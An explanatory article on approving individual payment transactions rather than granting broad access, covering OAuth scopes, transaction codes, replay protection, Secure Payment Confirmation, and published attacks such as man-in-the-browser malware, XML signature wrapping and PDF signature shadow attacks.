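# Authorizing a specific transaction rather than access to a resource

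## Approving access and approving one transaction

Transaction authorization means approving one action with its relevant details fixed in advance, such as a payment of €123.50 from a customer's bank account to a shop called Merchant A. Most computer systems use broader access permissions, which grant the right to use a resource or a class of operations, whatever the content of each use. A program with an access permission for payments can pay Merchant A €123.50 or pay a stranger €5,000.

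*OAuth 2.0 Rich Authorization Requests* (RFC 9396), an internet standard by Lodderstedt, Richer and Campbell, uses the payment to Merchant A as its usual example. The example gives the amount and currency, the shop's name and account number, and a reference line. The idea also applies outside payments. The *Transaction Confirmation White Paper* (2020) from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that writes login standards, lists consent to share specific data with a specific third party alongside consent to pay company X $1000 for product Y.

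### Logins, tokens and scopes

Authentication comes before either kind of approval. The *Glossary* in the digital identity guidelines from NIST, the US standards agency, defines it as proving possession and control of an authenticator, such as a password or a hardware key, that belongs to an account. Authorization is the decision about what that person or program may then do. NIST defines "authorize" as a decision to grant access, which fits how most systems work but leaves out the content of any single transaction.

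OAuth is the usual way to give a program limited access to somebody's account. Hardt (2012), in *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework*, explains it with a printing service that needs a customer's photos from a photo-sharing site. Without OAuth, she would give the printing service her password, and it could reach far more than the photos until she changed it. With OAuth, she logs in at an authorization server that the photo site trusts and approves the request there. The authorization server gives the printing service an access token, which the service presents to the photo site to show what she has authorized. The token has a lifetime and a scope, which is a short text label for a kind of access.

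For the payment to Merchant A, the label might be `payments`. Such a label works well for requests that stay the same from day to day. Lodderstedt and colleagues say scope is enough for read access to a user's profile but not for a transfer of 45 euros to Merchant A. The OAuth working group had argued over this in April 2019, when George Fletcher proposed separating "transactional authorization" from "capability authorization". Justin Richer agreed and described a scope as shorthand for a set of capabilities, worth defining only if many programs and requests can use it. A permanent label for one payment of €123.50 would not meet that condition.

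*The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework: Bearer Token Usage* (Jones and Hardt, 2012) states that scope values are for programs and not for display to users. The customer therefore approves whatever sentence the authorization server's designers chose to show instead.

### What a thief or a faulty program can do

Suppose the customer gives a shopping program a `payments` bearer token that lasts an hour. Jones and Hardt define a bearer token as one that anyone who holds it can use in any way that any other holder can. A thief who copies it from a server log or a compromised server can pay any account for the rest of the hour, up to the bank's limits. If the bank allows €1,000 per payment and the thief sends ten payments, the customer loses €10,000.

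A bug can cause a wrong payment even when no thief is involved. The program can misplace a decimal point and turn €123.50 into €12,350, or a bad lookup can select the wrong payee. If the bank checks only the scope, it accepts both orders because both are payments.

Now suppose the approval permits only the payment to Merchant A. The thief can still make the €123.50 payment that the customer wanted, but the bank compares the order for €12,350 with the approval and refuses it. This comparison does not prevent a duplicate payment if the program loses its connection and sends the order again, because the second order also matches the approved details. The example token in RFC 9396 lasts 3,600 seconds, so the payments interface needs some way to recognize an approval that the program has already used.

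Another OAuth defence against theft is the sender-constrained token, which works only for a program that can prove it has a secret. A thief who has the token but not the secret cannot use it. This does not prevent the decimal point error, because the faulty program has both. *Best Current Practice for OAuth 2.0 Security* (Lodderstedt, Bradley and colleagues) recommends sender-constrained tokens. It also recommends limiting each token to the particular actions a program needs and having the server check every request against those limits.

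Access permissions are still appropriate for some tasks. A budgeting program that reads a balance every morning would be unusable if its owner had to approve each reading. One example in RFC 9396 combines the two kinds of approval in a single request for continuing access to account information and for the one payment to Merchant A.

### Malware that changes a payment after login

Banks faced a harder version of the problem on their own websites in the 2000s. *Concepts against Man-in-the-Browser Attacks* (Gühring, 2006) describes malicious software that installs itself as a browser extension and waits for the customer to visit her bank's website.

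In the running example, the customer logs in to the real site over an encrypted connection, enters €123.50 and the account of Merchant A, and presses the button. The extension copies what she typed and replaces it with, say, €2,000 and the attacker's account. The browser then encrypts the altered order and sends it to the bank. The bank receives an ordinary request from a logged-in customer and cannot tell that the details were changed, so it pays €2,000 and returns a receipt. The extension restores the original details on the receipt page, and the customer reads that she has paid Merchant A €123.50.

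A one-time login code does not prevent the theft, however strong it is. The code correctly showed that the customer was present when she logged in, but the theft takes place afterwards, inside the session she opened. Gühring lists passwords, one-time codes, client certificates, biometrics and smart cards among the methods that fail when the computer is the only channel for transaction data, because the attacks work "on the transaction level, not on the authentication level".

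Asking for a second code at the moment of payment does not prevent fraud if the code is not tied to that payment. The *Transaction Authorization Cheat Sheet* from OWASP, a group that publishes guidance on software security, describes an attack that works when a bank uses the same code generator for logging in and approving payments. The customer enters a login code, and malware displays a false error message. She assumes she mistyped and enters a new code. The malware uses the first code to log in and the second to approve a fraudulent payment. According to OWASP, attackers use this method widely against online banking.

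Gühring reports that several European banks had by then worked out a better answer. After receiving an order, the bank sends the customer its details and a code for that order by another route, such as a text message. In his sample message, the bank asks the customer to enter a code if she wants to send 140 USD to a certain account number. In the attack above, the message would show €2,000 and an unfamiliar account, and a customer who read it would not enter the code. The method depends on the customer reading the message and on the attacker not controlling her phone as well as her computer. Gühring also warns that design mistakes are easy to make and can allow complex attacks.

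### Hashes, codes, signatures and replay

Software can check that an approval belongs to particular details by means of a few standard tools, which NIST defines.

A hash function turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. For an approved hash function, finding two different inputs with the same output is computationally infeasible, so the hash can represent the whole payment order. If the amount changes from €123.50 to €123.51, the hash no longer matches. But anyone, including an attacker, can compute a hash, so a matching hash is not evidence that the customer approved the order.

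With a message authentication code, the customer's device computes a checksum over the order using a secret key that it shares with the bank, and the bank repeats the calculation. An attacker without the key cannot alter the order and produce a matching code. But the bank also has the key and could have produced the code itself, so the code cannot settle a dispute in which the customer denies having approved the payment.

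The customer's device creates a digital signature with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with the matching public key. Since the bank does not need the private key, a signature is better evidence in such a dispute.

Neither tool prevents replay, in which an attacker captures a genuine message and sends it again. The signature on an order for €123.50 is still valid when the order is sent a second time. The usual defence is to include a nonce, a value that never repeats with the same key, and to refuse any order whose nonce has already appeared. Payment schemes differ a good deal in how they build in these codes.

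### Five steps

A scheme for approving one transaction has to perform five steps, whatever tools it uses. Most attacks on such schemes exploit a step that the designers left out or did badly.

1. **Fix the details.** The bank's server stores the amount and the payee before it asks for approval. OWASP advises generating the data for approval on the server, because malware can alter anything that the customer's computer supplies and then put false details in front of her. Designers also have to decide which details matter. For a bank transfer OWASP names the target account and the amount.

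2. **Show them to the approver.** The customer has to see €123.50 and Merchant A, preferably on something other than the computer where she typed the order. A bare request for a code gives her nothing to check.

3. **Tie the approval to the details.** Her code or signature must be valid for this order and for no other. If the same code would approve €2,000 to somebody else, showing her the right details has achieved very little.

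4. **Compare the approved details with the transaction about to run.** OWASP describes servers that approve one transaction and execute another, because the attacker slipped new payment data into the same message that carried the customer's code. Its advice is a final check tied to execution itself. In OAuth the authorization server collects the approval while the payments interface moves the money, so the approved details have to travel from one to the other.

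5. **Prevent reuse.** Each approval needs something unique in it, such as a random value or a sequence number, and a short period of validity. The bank must also refuse an approval that it has already accepted once. This catches the thief who replays a message and the program that sends the order twice.

The sequence of steps also matters, because malware can send a payment order in the background and overwrite its details while the customer is still typing her code, or try to skip the approval. OWASP therefore wants the server to control the sequence and suggests cancelling any approval as soon as the transaction data change.

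### Exact and bounded approval

The payment to Merchant A is an example of exact approval, which only one fully specified transaction can satisfy. Any transaction within stated limits can satisfy a bounded approval, such as the customer's approval of a purchase of up to €150 from Merchant A or Merchant B.

The difference is easy to put in terms of sets. Let *T* be all the transactions that the bank could carry out, and let *S* be those that satisfy the approval. The check before execution asks whether the proposed transaction *t* belongs to *S*. For an exact approval, *S* has one member. For the bounded approval above,

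*S* = { *t* in *T* : amount(*t*) ≤ €150 and payee(*t*) is Merchant A or Merchant B }.

With a plain `payments` permission, *S* contains every payment the interface offers. In all three cases, *S* does not determine how many times the program can use the approval. A limit of €150 per purchase allows €1,500 in total if the program can use the approval ten times, so a bounded approval usually needs a cap on the total or on the number of uses.

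How precisely a request identifies a transaction also depends on which details someone thought to include. In RFC 9396's example, the request omits the account the money will come from, so it fits a payment from any of the customer's accounts until she picks one while approving. The authorization server then adds her choice to the token.

Bounded approval is the weaker protection because it allows any transaction within the limits, including the worst one. If Merchant A lists an item at €123.50 but charges €149.99, the approval still holds as long as the charge is within the limits. People accept this because they often give approval before the exact transaction exists, as when a user sends an AI agent to find and buy something.

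A valid approval of either kind is evidence that somebody in control of the customer's key or device approved certain data. It does not prove that the customer read or understood the details, or that paying was wise. A fraudster who phones the customer and persuades her that she owes Merchant A €123.50 will get a payment with the right amount, the right payee and a fresh, genuine signature. OWASP accepts that social engineering remains possible whatever method a bank chooses, and asks only that the application not make it easier.

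## How an approval is tied to one transaction

Once the order for €123.50 is ready, the customer can tie her approval to it by typing a short code or having her device send a digital signature.

### Computing and checking a code

A common form of the short code is `Trunc(MAC_K(payee, amount, nonce))`. Here *K* is the secret key that the device and the bank share, the bank picks the nonce, and Trunc shortens the result to something a person can type. M'Raihi, Naccache and colleagues (2011), in *OCRA*, set out an open method of this kind for hardware tokens and apps. With their default settings and some invented numbers, it works like this:

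1. The bank stores the order: account 30417265 (Merchant A), 12,350 cents, nonce 90618842.
2. The customer's device receives these three values, or she types them in, and the device joins them into one string of bytes.
3. The device runs the string and *K* through HMAC, a message authentication code built from a hash function. The result is 20 bytes long.
4. The device shortens the result. The last four bits give a position between 0 and 15. The device reads four bytes from that position, drops the top bit, divides the number by one million and keeps the remainder, say 482913.
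5. The customer sends 482913. The bank repeats the calculation with its stored order and its own copy of *K*, and pays only if it gets the same number.

Suppose an attacker changes the payee in the stored order to account 58820913 after the customer has computed her code. The bank then joins different values, so HMAC gives an unrelated result, which shortens to, say, 071556. This does not match the customer's 482913, so the bank refuses the payment. The attacker cannot work out the right number without *K*. The code does not protect her if her device computed it over account 58820913, so it matters what the device showed her.

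A public-key signature follows the same steps, but the device and the bank use different keys. The device hashes the joined order and signs the hash with its private key. The bank gives the order it is about to execute, the signature and the customer's public key to a verification function, which returns true or false. If the payee has changed, the hash is different and the function returns false.

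In practice, a signature differs from a six-digit code in its length. A typical modern signature is 64 bytes, far too long to type, so the device needs a network connection or some other channel to send it to the bank. Because the signature doesn't have to be shortened, guessing one is infeasible, while guessing a six-digit code is only unlikely.

### How often a guess succeeds

There are one million six-digit codes. An attacker who may try five different codes against one order succeeds with probability

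5 / 1,000,000 = 1 in 200,000.

If the bank issues a new nonce after each failure, the right code changes every time and the probability is 1 − (1 − 1/1,000,000)⁵, which is almost exactly the same.

This is acceptable for one order but less so for a whole bank. An attacker with the login details of 100,000 customers can make 500,000 guesses, and the chance that at least one succeeds is about 39%. The bank should also count failures per customer, because if the limit of five applies to each order, the attacker can create 100 orders in one account and make 500 guesses, which raises the chance of success in that account to about 1 in 2,000.

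Shorter codes are proportionally easier to guess. M'Raihi and colleagues permit four-digit codes but do not generally recommend them, and five guesses at one have a 1 in 2,000 chance of success. British banks also shortened the codes produced by the handheld card readers they gave customers in the 2000s. In *Optimised to Fail*, Drimer, Murdoch and Anderson (2009) worked out the secret protocol by recording the traffic between cards and readers and imitating each in turn. They found that NatWest kept 20 bits of the message authentication code and Barclays kept 17. Seventeen bits allow 131,072 values, so an attacker who can work out the rest of the code has about a 1 in 26,000 chance of success with five guesses.

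### Using only part of the payee's account number

A code protects only the transaction details used to compute it, however long it is. For a transfer, NatWest's website gave the customer an eight-digit number to type into her reader. The first four digits were random and the last four were the end of the payee's account number, so the number did not include the amount.

In the running example, the customer's code covers only the digits 7265, so it is equally valid for every other account that ends in 7265. If endings are evenly spread, an attacker with one account has a 1 in 10,000 chance that its ending matches Merchant A's. That is 20 times the chance of guessing a six-digit code in five attempts, and the attacker uses up no attempts because the code is genuine.

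He can improve on this in two ways. With 100 accounts that all have different endings, he matches a given payment one time in 100. Or he can keep a single account and wait. If his malware runs on the computers of 10,000 customers who each make one payment, the chance that at least one of them pays an account with his ending is

1 − (1 − 1/10,000)^10,000 ≈ 63%.

When a match comes up, the attacker can also replace €123.50 with any amount the bank will transfer, because the code does not cover the amount. Drimer and colleagues attribute this design to a wish to save customers typing. If the computer and reader are connected, for example by a cable or a barcode that the reader scans, the calculation can include the whole account number and a long nonce without any typing.

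### Joining the fields without ambiguity

Even when every detail enters the code, the way the device joins them can undo the protection. Suppose it simply writes the amount in cents after the account number. The order for Merchant A becomes

30417265 followed by 12350 = 3041726512350.

If the bank also has seven-digit account numbers, there is another way to read that string:

3041726 followed by 512350 = 3041726512350.

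The customer's code for €123.50 to Merchant A is also valid for €5,123.50 to account 3041726, because the two orders have the same string. The message authentication code works correctly, but it protects only the string.

The usual remedy is a canonical encoding, a set of rules that gives every order exactly one string and every string exactly one order. One way is to write the length before each field:

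`payment; account 8:30417265; cents 5:12350; currency 3:EUR`

The other order now begins with `account 7:3041726`, so it gets a different code. The rules also have to specify one format for values that can be written in more than one way. If one computer writes 123.5 and another writes 123.50, the codes differ and the bank refuses a valid payment.

M'Raihi and colleagues specify the order of their fields and a separator, but their sample program can still encode two different challenges identically. It converts a numeric challenge to hexadecimal and fills the remaining space with zeros on the right. In hexadecimal, 12350 is 303E and 197600 is 303E0, so they become identical once the zeros are added. If a bank used the amount in cents as the whole challenge, a code for €123.50 would also approve €1,976.00. Sending a hash of the entire payment order avoids this because the hash always has the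 same length.

The encoding should also include the kind of approval. The British card readers had a mode called "respond", for answering a number from the bank's website, and one called "sign", for approving an account number and an amount. Drimer and colleagues found that the calculation used the same field for the website's number in "respond" and the account number in "sign". A "sign" code for £0 to account 12345678 was therefore also a correct "respond" code for the challenge 12345678. A fraudster could ask a customer to make a test payment of £0 and use her code to answer the bank's challenge. The risk was low at the time, because only the Barclays reader accepted £0 and Barclays did not use "respond". The German version of the readers removed the problem by adding a label for the mode to the calculation.

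Converting data to a standard form can create a collision. Okta's *A Breakdown of the New SAML Authentication Bypass Vulnerability* (2018) explains one in XML, a text format that many business systems use for messages. Most standard conversions delete comments before the signature is computed. An attacker can insert a comment in the middle of a user name without affecting the signature, and some software will read only the part of the name on one side of the comment. An encoding is safe only if it keeps everything that the receiving program will act on.

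### Who holds the key

Banks have delivered these codes in several ways. All rely on the bank's own server, but they differ in where the key is kept and what else has to work properly.

| Method | Where the key is | What else the bank and customer must trust |
|---|---|---|
| Card reader | In the chip on the bank card, with a copy at the bank | The reader, and every shop terminal that takes the same card |
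| Text message | No key; the bank stores the code with the order | The phone, the mobile network and the staff who issue SIM cards |
| Banking app | In the phone | The app and the phone's operating system |
| Secure Payment Confirmation | In the customer's passkey, with a second key in the browser's storage | The browser, the operating system and any service that copies the passkey between devices |

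With a Barclays card reader, the customer inserts her card, enters her PIN, types the account number and the amount, and copies the resulting code into the website. The reader contains no secret, so people can share readers, and Drimer and colleagues knew of at least one program that did the reader's job on an ordinary computer. Such a program is convenient, but it gives malware on the computer access to the card and the PIN. Criminals can also alter readers, sell them on eBay and collect card details from the buyers.

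Using the customer's existing debit card saved the banks money, because a device with its own trustworthy screen and signing key typically cost $100 or more at the time. But a tampered shop terminal can request banking codes from the same card while the customer believes she is only buying lunch. A separate card for banking would have prevented this, but NatWest refused to give one of the researchers a separate card. In later designs, the card does more of the work. eduMFA's *OCRA*, part of the manual for a login server, describes the DisplayTAN, a bank card that does all the cryptographic work and lets the customer check the payment details on the card.

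The text messages that Gühring described need no cryptography on the customer's side. The bank can pick a random code and store it with the order in its database. Only that record ties the code to the order, and the tie holds as long as the bank cancels the code whenever the order changes.

The weak point of sending codes to a phone is the phone number. Drimer and colleagues describe an attack on the Novalis Ubuntu Institute in South Africa. Criminals had already obtained the finance chief's banking login by phishing or malware. One of them went to a phone shop with a counterfeit ID and claimed to be her driver. The number he gave the shop to check his claim belonged to an accomplice, who pretended to be the finance chief. The shop issued a new SIM card, and the criminals received the bank's codes and emptied an account of 90,460 rand, about £6,000.

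**Banking apps.** Mennes, writing for OneSpan, which sells such products, describes the app method in *Performing dynamic linking in a compliant, convenient way*. The bank sends the order to the phone in an encrypted notification. The app displays it, the customer approves with a fingerprint or face scan, and the phone computes the code from the order and returns it over the internet. Since nobody types anything, the calculation can include every detail in full. If the customer is banking on a computer, the website can instead show a coloured barcode containing the encrypted order, which she scans with her phone or a dedicated device.

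Apps can also handle a batch, such as a company's monthly salaries. Mennes recommends including a hash of all the payments in the calculation, so that changing one salary invalidates the approval of the whole batch. Because the approver cannot realistically check hundreds of names, he suggests showing the riskiest payments or a random selection.

### Secure Payment Confirmation

The newest of these methods works inside the web browser. *Secure Payment Confirmation* (2026), a draft standard from the web standards body W3C, builds on passkeys, which are key pairs that replace passwords. When the customer logs in with a passkey, her device signs a random challenge from the website. A bank could put the payment details into that challenge, but then every bank would need its own format, and the browser would show the customer nothing about the payment.

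In the draft, when a customer buys from Merchant A, the shop tells her bank about the purchase, and the bank replies with a random challenge and the identifiers of her passkeys. The shop passes these to the browser together with the amount and its own name. The browser shows the payment in a window that the shop's web page cannot alter, and the customer approves it, for example with a fingerprint. Her device signs the challenge, the amount, the payee and the card details that the browser displayed. The shop forwards the signature to the bank, which checks each field against what it expected.

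The merchant supplies the details that the customer sees, so the bank must compare the signed details with the order it received. W3C gives the example of a merchant that tells the bank it is charging $100 but gives the browser a total of $1. The customer approves $1 and the signature is genuine, but the signed total does not match the $100 order, so the bank can refuse it. In an ordinary online purchase, the bank has to trust the merchant about the amount shown on the checkout page.

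The signed data identify the payee only by the shop's displayed name, its web address or both, and contain no account number. The bank therefore needs another reliable way to connect the payee with the account that will receive the money.

The signed data also carry a label, `payment.get`, which separates payments from logins. If a bank uses one passkey for both and doesn't check the label, it could accept a payment signature as a login. A malicious shop could then use the signature from a purchase to get into the customer's bank account. The two modes of the card readers could be confused in the same way, and the bank prevents both problems by including the purpose in the signed data and checking it.

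Many people sync their passkeys across their devices, so a passkey's signature no longer shows which device they used. Some regulators want evidence that the user has a particular device. W3C addresses this with the browser bound key, a second key that never leaves one device and signs the same data. The bank must also check the passkey's signature, because otherwise an attacker posing as a shop could substitute his own browser bound key.

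Adoption is at an early stage. Mastercard and Visa presented pilots that compared the method with ordinary passkey use, according to Merchant Advisory Group's *2024 W3C TPAC Recap* (2024). According to the March minutes of W3C's *Web Payments Working Group* (2026), Darwin Yang of Google presented a function that lets a shop check which features of the method a browser supports, and said it was coming to Chrome. The July draft lists only one such feature, storing the browser bound key in secure hardware.

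### Making an approval fresh and usable once

A counter and a nonce both help the bank to refuse old codes, but in different ways.

A counter increases each time the device computes a code, and the bank rejects any code with an old counter value. M'Raihi and colleagues make both the counter and the clock time optional, and warn that a signature with neither may be open to replay. The bank also has to accept gaps between counter values. In M'Raihi and colleagues' method, the device raises its counter at every calculation but the server raises its own only after a successful attempt, so an abandoned attempt leaves the device's counter ahead of the server's. The British cards raised their counter whenever somebody inserted them into a reader, and large gaps were common.

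A counter prevents a code from being reused but doesn't show when the code was generated. Barclays relied on a counter and sent no nonce. Drimer and colleagues describe how a tampered shop terminal could exploit this by collecting codes from a customer's card during a purchase. A criminal would then phone the customer about a "suspicious transaction" at that shop and talk her into revealing her login details. The stored codes would still work if she had not logged in since the purchase.

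A nonce from the bank prevents this if it is long enough. NatWest's had four digits. The tampered terminal can collect 100 codes from the card, each for a different random nonce and all for the attacker's own account. The attacker later logs in and requests challenges until the site produces a nonce for which he has a code. Each challenge has a 1 in 100 chance of matching, so 100 challenges give him about a 63% chance of success (1 − 0.99¹⁰⁰). With an eight-digit nonce, the same 100 codes and 100 challenges would give him about a 1 in 10,000 chance.

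Approvals also need an expiry time. The requests in W3C's draft last at most an hour, and the browser may set a lower limit. A short period is safer, but it has to leave the customer time to find her phone and read the details.

### Retries and duplicate payments

Refusing every repeated message causes a problem when a shopping program loses its connection before the bank replies. The program cannot determine whether Merchant A was paid. If it does not try again, Merchant A may never be paid, but if it sends a new order, the customer may pay twice.

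Payment interfaces commonly use an idempotency key to avoid paying the same order twice. The key is an identifier that the program attaches to an order and includes again if it resends the order. The bank stores the key with the result of the first attempt. If the order arrives again, the bank returns the first receipt without moving any more money. If the same key arrives with a different amount or payee, the bank should report an error.

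An idempotency key does not replace a single-use approval, because the program chooses the key and a faulty program can attach a new one to each retry. The bank can guard against this by allowing only one key per approval, or by using the approval's nonce as the key.

If two copies of the order reach two servers at once, both servers may find the approval unused and pay. To prevent this, the servers need a shared operation that checks the approval and marks it as used in a single step, so that only one of them can succeed. Recording the payment in the same step also helps if a server crashes, because the bank could otherwise be left with a used approval and no payment, or a payment and an approval that still works.

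### Changes between approval and execution

Some payments run days after the customer approves them. Suppose she approves a Friday payment of €123.50 to "Merchant A", a name in her list of saved payees. On Wednesday an attacker edits the list and replaces Merchant A's account number with his own. If the code covered only the name, it still matches on Friday and the attacker gets the money. The code therefore has to cover the account number. If the approval refers to anything else that can change, such as a shopping basket or an invoice at a web address, the code has to cover the contents and not just the reference.

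The bank should therefore store the approved order as a record that nobody can edit, so that any change creates a new order, which needs a new approval. Just before paying, the bank recomputes the code or verifies the signature over the values it is about to send to the payment network, because checking an earlier copy would miss any change made since. Proposals for AI agents use the same technique, with a hash of the exact action recomputed just before it runs.

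This check covers only the details in the approval. The customer's balance, the exchange rate or the shop's stock may have changed by Friday. The bank can ignore such changes, check them separately or include them in the approval. For a purchase in dollars, for example, the order could state the dollar price and the highest amount in euros that the customer will pay.

### When the final amount is unknown

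The price of a grocery order may change once the shop has weighed the vegetables, and a hotel does not know what a guest will take from the minibar. An approval for an exact amount cannot work in these cases, because there is no final amount yet to put into the code.

One solution is a bounded approval. Suppose Merchant A estimates €123.50 and the customer approves any amount up to €150. Her code covers the payee, the nonce, the €150 figure and a label marking it as a maximum. When the merchant charges €131.20, the bank verifies the code using the €150 maximum, then separately checks that the charge doesn't exceed it. The code is evidence that she approved the limit, not the final price, so if she disputes the charge, someone has to check what the merchant delivered.

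Goods may also arrive in two parcels. If the shop charges €80 for the first and €51.20 for the second, the bank has to keep a running total, and €18.80 of the approved amount remains. The bank also needs a rule for when the approval closes, such as at the final delivery or on an expiry date, so that the €18.80 does not stay available.

The other solution is to ask the customer again. If the customer approves €123.50 and the final price is higher, the shop needs a new approval. This keeps each approval exact, but the customer has to be available when the price becomes known. Many systems combine the two solutions by setting a limit that allows for ordinary variation and asking again if the price exceeds it. European law has its own rules for such cases.

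### Verifying one part of a message and acting on another

Even a bank that does all of this correctly can pay the wrong account if its software checks one order in a message and executes another. The best-documented form of this failure is XML signature wrapping.

An XML signature can cover one part of a message and point to that part by an identifier. Suppose the customer's order for €123.50 has the identifier 123 and sits in the body of the message, where the bank's payment program expects it. An attacker who gets hold of the message does the following:

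1. He moves the signed order, unchanged, into a new element elsewhere in the message.
2. He writes his own order, for €2,000 to account 58820913, and puts it in the body.
3. He sends the altered message to the bank.

The bank's verification program looks for identifier 123, finds the original order in its new place and confirms that the signature is valid. It passes only the result "true" to the payment program, which reads the order in the body and pays €2,000. The cryptography worked correctly, but the two programs read different orders.

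*On Breaking SAML* (Somorovsky, Mayer and colleagues, 2012) tested 14 systems that use SAML, an XML language that lets one organization vouch for a user's identity to another. It found critical wrapping flaws in 11 of them, including products from Salesforce and IBM. With a single signed message, even an expired one, an attacker could log in as anybody else. He could often get such a message by registering as an ordinary user.

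Patches for particular versions of the attack have tended not to last. After the researchers reported the flaw, Salesforce began rejecting messages that contained more than one identity statement. Manual testing found no way around the fix, but a few months later the team's automated tool bypassed it by hiding the extra statement inside a different element.

Wrapping can also defeat replay protection. *XML Signature Wrapping Still Considered Harmful* (Höller, Krumeich and Lo Iacono, 2021) examined the specification for Germany's electronic patient records, in which a patient logs in by signing a fresh challenge from the server. An attacker with an old login message could move the expired, signed challenge elsewhere in the message and put a fresh, unsigned one in its place. Both checks would then succeed, because the signature check would use the old challenge and the freshness check would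 use the new one. The researchers found this flaw in the specification and did not try the attack on a running system, where other defences might have stopped it.

Two parsers can also disagree within a single program. In 2025, GitHub's *Sign in as anyone* described a flaw in ruby-saml, a library that used two different XML parsers during verification. Researchers built messages in which each parser found a different signature. The library checked a forged identity statement against a forged hash, and separately checked a genuine signature over a different hash. Both checks passed, although the genuine signature did not cover the forged statement. Later that year, PortSwigger's *The Fragile Lock* showed new wrapping attacks on a version of the library already patched against earlier ones. One attack made the conversion to standard form fail and return an empty string, so the library checked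 the hash of that empty string.

Somorovsky and colleagues propose a more general remedy, in which the verification program passes on only the data it has hashed, so that the next program has nothing else to read. They admit that this is hard to add to existing systems, where the verifier may be a separate product that forwards whole messages. Alternatively, the verifier can mark the verified parts with a random value that an attacker cannot guess, and the payment program can accept only those parts.

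New payment systems can avoid most of the difficulty by using a simpler format. JSON Web Signature, for example, signs the content as one string, exactly as the sender transmits it, so there are no separately signed parts to move around. The bank verifies that string, then decodes it into an account number and an amount, and uses only those values to make the payment.

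## Whether the signer sees what is signed

A valid signature shows the bank which bits a key signed, but not what the customer saw on the screen when she approved the payment. If the program displayed the order incorrectly, or displayed a different order from the one being signed, she can sign a payment to somebody else while believing it is to Merchant A.

In 1998, Peter Landrock and Torben Pedersen of the security company Cryptomathic gave the goal its usual name, "what you see is what you sign", or WYSIWYS. According to Cryptomathic's *What is WYSIWYS?*, a WYSIWYS system can demonstrate that the text on the signer's screen is authentic, and it lets her sign only if nobody has tampered with the document.

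### Bits and renderings

In *Motivations for a theoretical approach to WYSIWYS*, Lioy, Ramunno and colleagues call the slogan "what you see is what you sign" (WYSIWYS) "intrinsically wrong". A signer's key signs bits, but she sees only one of several possible renderings of them. The recipient's computer later produces another, perhaps with different software, fonts and settings. The slogan also covers only what the signer sees, although a dispute usually depends on what the recipient read as well.

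They therefore propose a different requirement. Let *doc* be the signed bits, *F*<sub>S</sub> everything the signer's computer does to display them, and *F*<sub>V</sub> everything the verifier's computer does. Then

*F*<sub>S</sub>(*doc*) ≡ *F*<sub>V</sub>(*doc*),

where ≡ means "has the same meaning as". This has to hold whenever anybody checks the signature, on any computer. The two displays need not look identical. An order sent by fax is still good even though the copy is blurrier than the original, as long as it is complete and unambiguous.

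This definition is hard to meet because nobody can test a document on software that does not exist yet. Lioy and colleagues also leave it to a future formal model to define when two displays have the same meaning. For payments, the definition needs a small change. The recipient is usually the bank's software, which extracts an account number and moves money without displaying the order, so what the customer reads has to match what that software will do.

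If the customer signs a fixed visual format, such as a picture of her payment order, there is much less room for disagreement than with a word-processor file, because fonts and page layout no longer matter. The strict argument still applies, because a program has to turn the picture file into coloured dots, and it can shrink the picture until a decimal point vanishes or crop off the last line. The bigger difficulty is that the bank's software needs an account number, not a picture of one. If the order also carries the number as text, the picture and the text can differ, and somebody has to check that they match.

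The device could also sign a record of what the customer saw, as it does in Secure Payment Confirmation. But the record is only as reliable as the program that made it, and malware can show €123.50 on the screen while writing €2,000 in the record.

Strictly speaking, Lioy and colleagues are right, but the practical risk depends on how complicated the rendering is. A small device can reliably turn the code for the digit 7 into the shape of a 7. Rendering a PDF is much more complicated, since the format's specification runs to about 1,300 pages.

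Their notation also helps to separate three failures:

- A document allows more than one rendering, so the signer and the verifier have the same bits but read different things.
- A compromised computer displays one document and passes another to the signing key. Perfect rendering is no help here.
- The signing device receives only a hash. It can display the hash accurately, but the hash means nothing to the person reading it.

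### Signed PDF files that change their appearance

A PDF is a collection of numbered objects, such as pages, fonts and images, with a table that lists where each one is stored. A program that changes the file normally leaves the old content alone and appends new objects and a new table. A signature covers only the bytes present at signing, so the hash still matches after later additions. The format allows these additions so that a second party can sign the same contract or a reader can attach a note.

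The viewer therefore has to distinguish harmless additions from harmful ones. *1 Trillion Dollar Refund* (Mladenov, Mainka and colleagues, 2019) described ways to change what a signed file displayed without invalidating its signature. The attacks worked on 21 of the 22 applications tested, SecureWorld reported. The researchers recommended a warning whenever a file contains anything outside the signature's range, but that would also flag a legitimate second signature. Vendors instead listed dangerous object types that later additions may not contain.

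These fixes assumed that the attacker first gets hold of the file after the signature is on it. Mainka, Mladenov and Rohlmann (2021), in *Shadow Attacks*, considered an attacker who also helps to write the document, such as an employee who drafts a contract for the boss to sign. One of their examples is a bank transfer form:

1. The attacker fills the payee fields with his own name and account number. He then gives each field an overlay, a second piece of text that hides the real value, and puts the details of the charity UNICEF there.
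2. The signer sees a donation to UNICEF and signs.
3. The attacker appends a change that replaces the overlay. The viewer confirms that the stored field values have not changed and treats the new overlay as harmless. It reports a valid signature and displays the attacker's account.

In this attack, the signer's key signed data that already contained the attacker's account number, but the display made the transaction look correct.

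In another version, the attacker leaves the text unchanged and appends a new font in which the shapes of the digits are swapped. An account number stored as US90 5628 3174 5628 3174 then appears on screen as US01 2345 6789 2345 6789. Copying the number from the file still gives the original, so a clerk and a payment program could read different account numbers in the same signed document.

The researchers sorted their attacks into three groups. "Hide" attacks cover the real content with something like an image, which the attacker removes after the signature. "Replace" attacks include the overlay attack and the font attack. In "hide-and-replace" attacks, the file contains two complete versions of the content, and the attacker appends a table that points to the hidden version.

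The researchers tested 29 viewers, counting the Windows, macOS and Linux versions of a program separately. Sixteen, including those from Adobe and Foxit, were vulnerable to at least one attack, and 12 of these were vulnerable to all three groups of attacks. Another ten had what the researchers call a limited vulnerability: they gave the same warning for a malicious change as for a permitted one, such as a second signature, so users could not tell the two apart from the warning. The remaining three, all on macOS, reported an invalid signature after any addition. This stops the attacks, but it also means that adding a second signature to a contract makes the first appear invalid.

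Mainka and colleagues tested the latest versions again on 7 December 2020, seven months after reporting the flaws, and found that vendors had fixed 15 of the 26 affected applications. Adobe's software now compares the document with and without the later additions, which is a more direct test of whether the content has changed than checking for forbidden objects. Foxit checks the additions against what the document's permissions allow. LibreOffice used to flag only changes inside the signed range of bytes. It now shows the user that a document with later additions is only partly signed, and its developers agreed to mark the signature invalid if an addition changes the content.

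The researchers wrote a detector to catch such files before anyone signs them. It looks for covered text and hidden second versions, and it recognized the sample files from their own attack tool. It cannot sensibly screen for "replace" attacks before signing, because ordinary documents also contain several fonts and pre-filled forms. Cryptomathic mentions two later attacks, from May 2021, on certified PDFs, which are signed files whose author allows certain changes after signing.

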